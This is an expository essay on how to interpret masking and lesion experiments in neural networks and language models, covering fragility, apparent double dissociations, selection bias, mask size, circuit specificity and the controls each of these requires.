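A task can be fragile even if the network is good at it, as with the bird classifier. Suppose that a network answers correctly whenever the right answer scores higher than its closest rival, and that the margin between them is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean margin is 4 on an easy task and 2 on a harder one, so the intact network gets almost 100% and 97.7% right. If a mask lowers every margin by 2, accuracy falls to 97.7% on the easy task and to 50% on the harder one. The mask lowers the margins equally on both tasks, but it looks as if it removed units used only for the harder one.

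Networks tend to lose the items they learned first only after losing the others. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a network with 100 hidden units on pairs of input and output patterns. Some pairs followed a common rule and others were arbitrary, and within each kind one set appeared 20 times as often as the other. The network learned regular and frequent items faster, and by the end of training their outputs were furthest from the threshold for an error. These items therefore survived the most damage, whether Bullinaria removed hidden units or connections, shrank all the weights or added noise to them. The order in which a network learned its tasks can give some indication of which will be the most fragile.

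Fragility can even produce an apparent double dissociation, as Bullinaria describes in *Dissociation in Connectionist Systems*. With light damage, the network did better on frequent irregular items than on rare regular ones, and with heavier damage it did worse on them. The earlier argument that fragility can't explain a double dissociation assumed that every mask harms the more fragile task more. Here, which task is more fragile depends on the severity of the damage. An invented example shows the pattern:

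| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 100% |
| Mask A | 70% | 95% |
| Mask B | 50% | 20% |

The apparent double dissociation between masks A and B may arise in a network with no division of labour, simply because B is the more severe mask. Mask A damages task 1 more than task 2, and mask B damages task 2 more than task 1, but B does more damage than A to both tasks.

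To rule this out, one has to compare the two masks on the same task. With $D(A,1)$ for the drop on task 1 under mask A, the requirement is

$$D(A,1) > D(B,1) \quad \text{and} \quad D(B,2) > D(A,2)$$

Suppose the drop on each task depended only on a mask's overall severity and grew with it. Then the first inequality would imply that A is more severe than B, and the second would imply the opposite. Both can't be true, so a single scale of severity cannot explain the result, even if the tasks' curves cross. The double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues includes this requirement.

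### A double dissociation without modules

Some patients with brain damage read concrete words, such as "cup", much better than abstract ones, such as "fact", while others do the reverse. One patient read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, and another read 36% and 55%. David Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) reports the same pattern, called a double dissociation, in a network with no separate system for either kind of word, so the pattern need not mean that the brain has two such systems.

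The network came from earlier work by Plaut and Tim Shallice, who had given concrete words richer meanings. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten units in between. Ten more "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units and adjusted an approximate meaning towards the exact meaning of a known word. The network learned to pronounce 40 words through their meanings.

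Plaut then removed connections at random, which differs from masking units but tests the same inference. Removing connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete ones. *Commentary on Thomas* attributes the difference to concrete words having more features. They therefore benefit more from the feedback among meaning units and depend less on the direct path from the letters, so damage to that path impairs them less than abstract words.

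Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module". The two sites do different jobs, and the two kinds of word need those jobs to different degrees, so we should expect opposite deficits. This seems right, but it doesn't make the original inference valid. The damage shows that the sites differ, but a researcher would still be wrong to label them "the abstract-word system" and "the concrete-word system", just as it would be wrong to label a transistor "the Donkey Kong transistor".

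A further problem is that random damage at either site in Plaut's network sometimes produced the less usual deficit. Malharin and colleagues examined this in a simpler network with 51 letter units and 113 meaning units, which learned 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They trained it from ten random starting points, made ten copies of each trained network and removed between 10% and 80% of one kind of connection. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete ones. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more.

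Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results from the letter connections as a double dissociation, since neuropsychologists traditionally need only one patient of each kind. But with 100 damaged copies, a few exceptions are unsurprising. If the difference between the two deficits is normally distributed and leans towards abstract words by one standard deviation on average, about 16 of the 100 copies would lean the other way by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) makes this argument using another network with only one route from input to output, in which apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve.

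How Malharin and colleagues measured the deficits may also matter. They calculated the distance between a word's correct pattern of features and the network's output. If damage reduced every output to zero, the distance for a word with $k$ features would be $\sqrt{k}$. That is 4 for a concrete word with 16 features and 2 for an abstract word with 4, even though the network would have lost both meanings completely. Counting the words it still identified correctly would avoid this.

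Very small networks can produce double dissociations for another reason. Each output unit adds up contributions from all the hidden units, and the positive and negative contributions partly cancel. In Bullinaria's network with 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total, so removing one could reverse the output. Few were that large with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria found that avoiding this effect can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires, and that the apparent double dissociations then become single ones. Dager and colleagues' 128-unit network and Plaut's network, which has ten-unit layers, are small enough for this to be a concern.

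Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on this question, concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, can't reliably uncover cognitive structure, and that each case needs other evidence. Masking studies have an advantage over studies of patients because researchers can use a ranking to predict which function each mask should harm before they apply it, whereas a neurologist may notice a striking patient among hundreds. This advantage disappears if researchers try many masks and report only the selective ones.

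### Choosing and testing units on the same data

If researchers select units by how much damage masking them does, some of that damage will be due to chance. Suppose a network has 1,000 units, none of which serves colour more than shape. The researchers mask each unit in turn and test the network on 200 pictures for each function. Each mask changes the result on 20 pictures per function, with gains and losses equally likely. The change in accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ pictures, or 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between the two functions has a standard deviation of 3.2 points. The largest of 1,000 such differences is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. So masking the best "colour unit" will appear to harm colour by about 10 points more than shape, although the expected difference on new pictures is zero.

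The solution is to choose the units using one set of data and measure the damage on another. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (December 2025) did this for 67 grammatical rules of English. Each rule had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers tested seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They ranked each model's units using half of the pairs, then masked the top-ranked units and tested the model on the other half.

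The researchers also checked whether the two halves of the data selected the same units. Between 63% and 95% of the top 1% of units matched, depending on the rule, compared with about 1% when the researchers used only grammatical sentences and labelled them at random. Yet the rules with the most repeatable units were not the ones for which masking did the most damage, so a stable response to a rule does not show that the model relies on the units that respond.

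Testing on separate data rules out luck, but not the influence of a pattern that both halves of the data share. Here, a computer program generated the sentence pairs, so both halves contain the same sentence patterns. The researchers therefore repeated the selection with other collections of sentences, some of them natural, and found that the selected units overlapped significantly more than chance would produce. A stricter check of the units' effect would be to mask units chosen from one collection and test on another.

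### Masks large enough to harm anything

As mentioned earlier, the top-ranked units in this study did little more harm than random ones once the mask covered 5% of all units. Adding the results for 1% shows where the advantage shrinks. The figures are average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers set units to zero:

| Share of units masked | Top-ranked units | Random units | Difference |
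|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

Increasing the share of masked units from 1% to 5% added 7.56 points to the damage from masking top-ranked units and 11.04 points to the damage from masking random ones. Masking the additional top-ranked units therefore did no more damage than masking additional random units, and perhaps less. A researcher who tested only the 5% mask might have concluded that the ranking hardly works or, without the random control, might have attributed all 15 points of damage to the loss of grammar units.

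The loss also varied widely between models. With the 1% mask, Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, but DeepSeek lost only 0.76. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss falls from 7.61 to 3.93 points. The replacement value also mattered. Setting every masked unit to the mean activation over all units and layers led to a loss of 7.88 points for top-ranked units and 5.82 for random ones. That mean can be an unnatural value for most units, which may be why random masking did so much more harm than it did when masked units were set to zero.

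These results show that the top-ranked units matter for the rule used to select them. They don't show that the units matter only for grammar, because the researchers didn't test each mask on the other rules or on tasks unrelated to grammar. The researchers also ranked units by their response to an odd choice of noun or verb in a grammatical sentence. Of the units selected for agreement between words, 13.3% were also selected by this ranking, but only 5.7% to 8.2% were also selected for other grammatical rules. Some of the agreement units may therefore respond to anything unexpected.

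Masking a very small part of a model can badly impair it. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six language models to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They set weights, rather than activations, to zero. Their "core" lesion removed the 1% of weights that seemed most important across the three languages. This reduced the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. They concluded that the brain's response depends on a shared core of language processing, and that these weights capture it.

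The lesion also destroyed the model's ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better) rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing at random from the model's vocabulary would have given a perplexity of only about 150,000. A model this badly damaged would probably fail at predicting anything.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this general corruption could partly explain the weaker predictions. They offer two arguments against it but consider neither decisive. The first is that removing random weights did less harm. However, their importance score multiplies a weight's size by its accumulated gradients, so the core lesion tends to remove large weights, while random weights are mostly smaller. The second is that the losses were concentrated in the brain's language areas. But the intact models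 predicted activity best in those areas, so any kind of damage could lower the predictions most there.

Their own proposals would address the problem better. One is to remove different percentages of the weights and see how the effects grow. The other is to compare lesions that remove different weights but do equal damage to the model's general language ability. If brain prediction fell equally under all these lesions, it would be tracking general language ability.

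The lesions for single languages are more convincing because the worst-affected group changed with the lesion, which uniform damage to the model can't easily explain. Removing weights that were important mainly for English reduced predictions most for English speakers, and the French and Chinese lesions likewise had their largest effects for speakers of those languages. These effects were smaller than those of the core lesion, and the English and French lesions each affected speakers of the other language more than speakers of Chinese.

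### Circuits that every task needs

A mask can do far more harm than a random one without being specific to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, tested this with five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers scored the parts of the model with two methods related to attribution patching, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of parts kept in at least half of the examples. They set the circuit to zero and tested the model on 200 new examples.

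With $\Delta_A^B$ for the loss of accuracy on task $A$ when the circuit for task $B$ is masked, they defined a specificity gap:

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If the gap is zero, masking a task's own circuit does no more harm than masking another task's. The researchers calculated it for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and for circuits made of single neurons:

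| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

For most tasks, masking the component circuits did clearly more damage than masking random components of the same number and kind. This is because the circuits consist mostly of parts that every task needs, but a researcher using only that control would have concluded that they were specialised. In one model, all six circuits shared 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mainly attended to the marker that opens every text.

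The component masks may also have been too large to reveal any specificity. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of an EAP-IG circuit consisted of feed-forward blocks. Each model has 234 components, of which 26 are feed-forward blocks. The top 10% of components is 23, so a circuit could include most of these blocks. Almost any task would fail without them, and too few blocks would remain for an equally large random control.

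The researchers partly addressed this by masking smaller sets of components, those found in every example's circuit. They compared components shared by two tasks with those exclusive to one. Masking the shared components did the most damage for every task except addition. Masking the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, masking the components exclusive to one task's circuit harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. So the size of the masked sets doesn't fully explain the low specificity.

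The neuron circuits are much more specific, which agrees with what Han and colleagues found. But few neurons recur from one example of a task to the next, so a neuron circuit covers only a small part of what the model uses on any one example. The neuron circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John was an exception, because masking it didn't change accuracy on that task.

The circuits also depended on the scoring method. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks. What looks like a shared mechanism may therefore partly reflect the scoring method's bias toward certain components.

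### The controls that a masking study needs

Each of the errors above calls for a different control, and no single control excludes them all:

| Control | Error that it excludes |
|---|---|
| Random masks of the same size in the same layers | Losing that many units from those layers would do as much harm whatever they were |
| Other masks that do equal damage to the main function | The function is simply the first to fail |
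| Several mask sizes | The selectivity exists at only one size, or reverses as the damage grows |
| Separate data for choosing and testing units | The units did unusual damage by chance |
| A full table of masks against functions | The units supply something that other functions need too |
| Several trained networks | The result is an accident of one network |

Random masks should match the top-ranked units in number, layer and activation size, for the reasons given earlier. The grammar study describes its controls only as a random share of the units, so they may not have come from the same layers as the top-ranked units. A test also needs many random masks, because their effects vary. If the top-ranked mask were no different from 99 random ones, it would have a 1% chance of doing more selective damage than all of them. Kharyuk and colleagues report no random masks for their test of erased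 pictures.

Comparing the top-ranked mask with a random mask that does equal damage can test whether the grammar test is just more fragile than other tasks, which a random mask of equal size can't. In the grammar study, masking the top 0.5% of units lowered the grammar score by 5.34 points. Linear interpolation between the results for 1% and 5% suggests that a random mask would have to cover about 2.3% of the units to do the same damage. The researchers could then test both masks on arithmetic. If neither mask harmed arithmetic, the grammar test would just be more fragile. If only the random mask harmed it, fragility could not explain why the top-ranked mask did not.

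Testing several sizes makes this matching possible and shows whether two damage curves cross, as they did in Bullinaria's network. A null result at the smallest sizes doesn't rule out specialisation, because redundancy may be hiding the units' role.

The full table should include functions that the researchers expect to spare, and some simple ones that the main function might depend on, as addition might depend on copying digits. Each row shows which functions a mask harms, and each column shows whether other masks harm the same function as much. Comparing masks within a column is how the component circuits were found.

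Repeating the whole procedure in separately trained networks guards against accidents of small size or random starting weights. The units will differ from network to network, but the pattern of damage should recur. If the ranking made no difference, each network would have at most an even chance of showing the predicted double dissociation, and ten out of ten networks would show it less than once in 1,000 attempts. Few researchers can afford to train ten large language models from scratch, but they can use several existing ones, as Han and colleagues did with six. These models often learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent networks.
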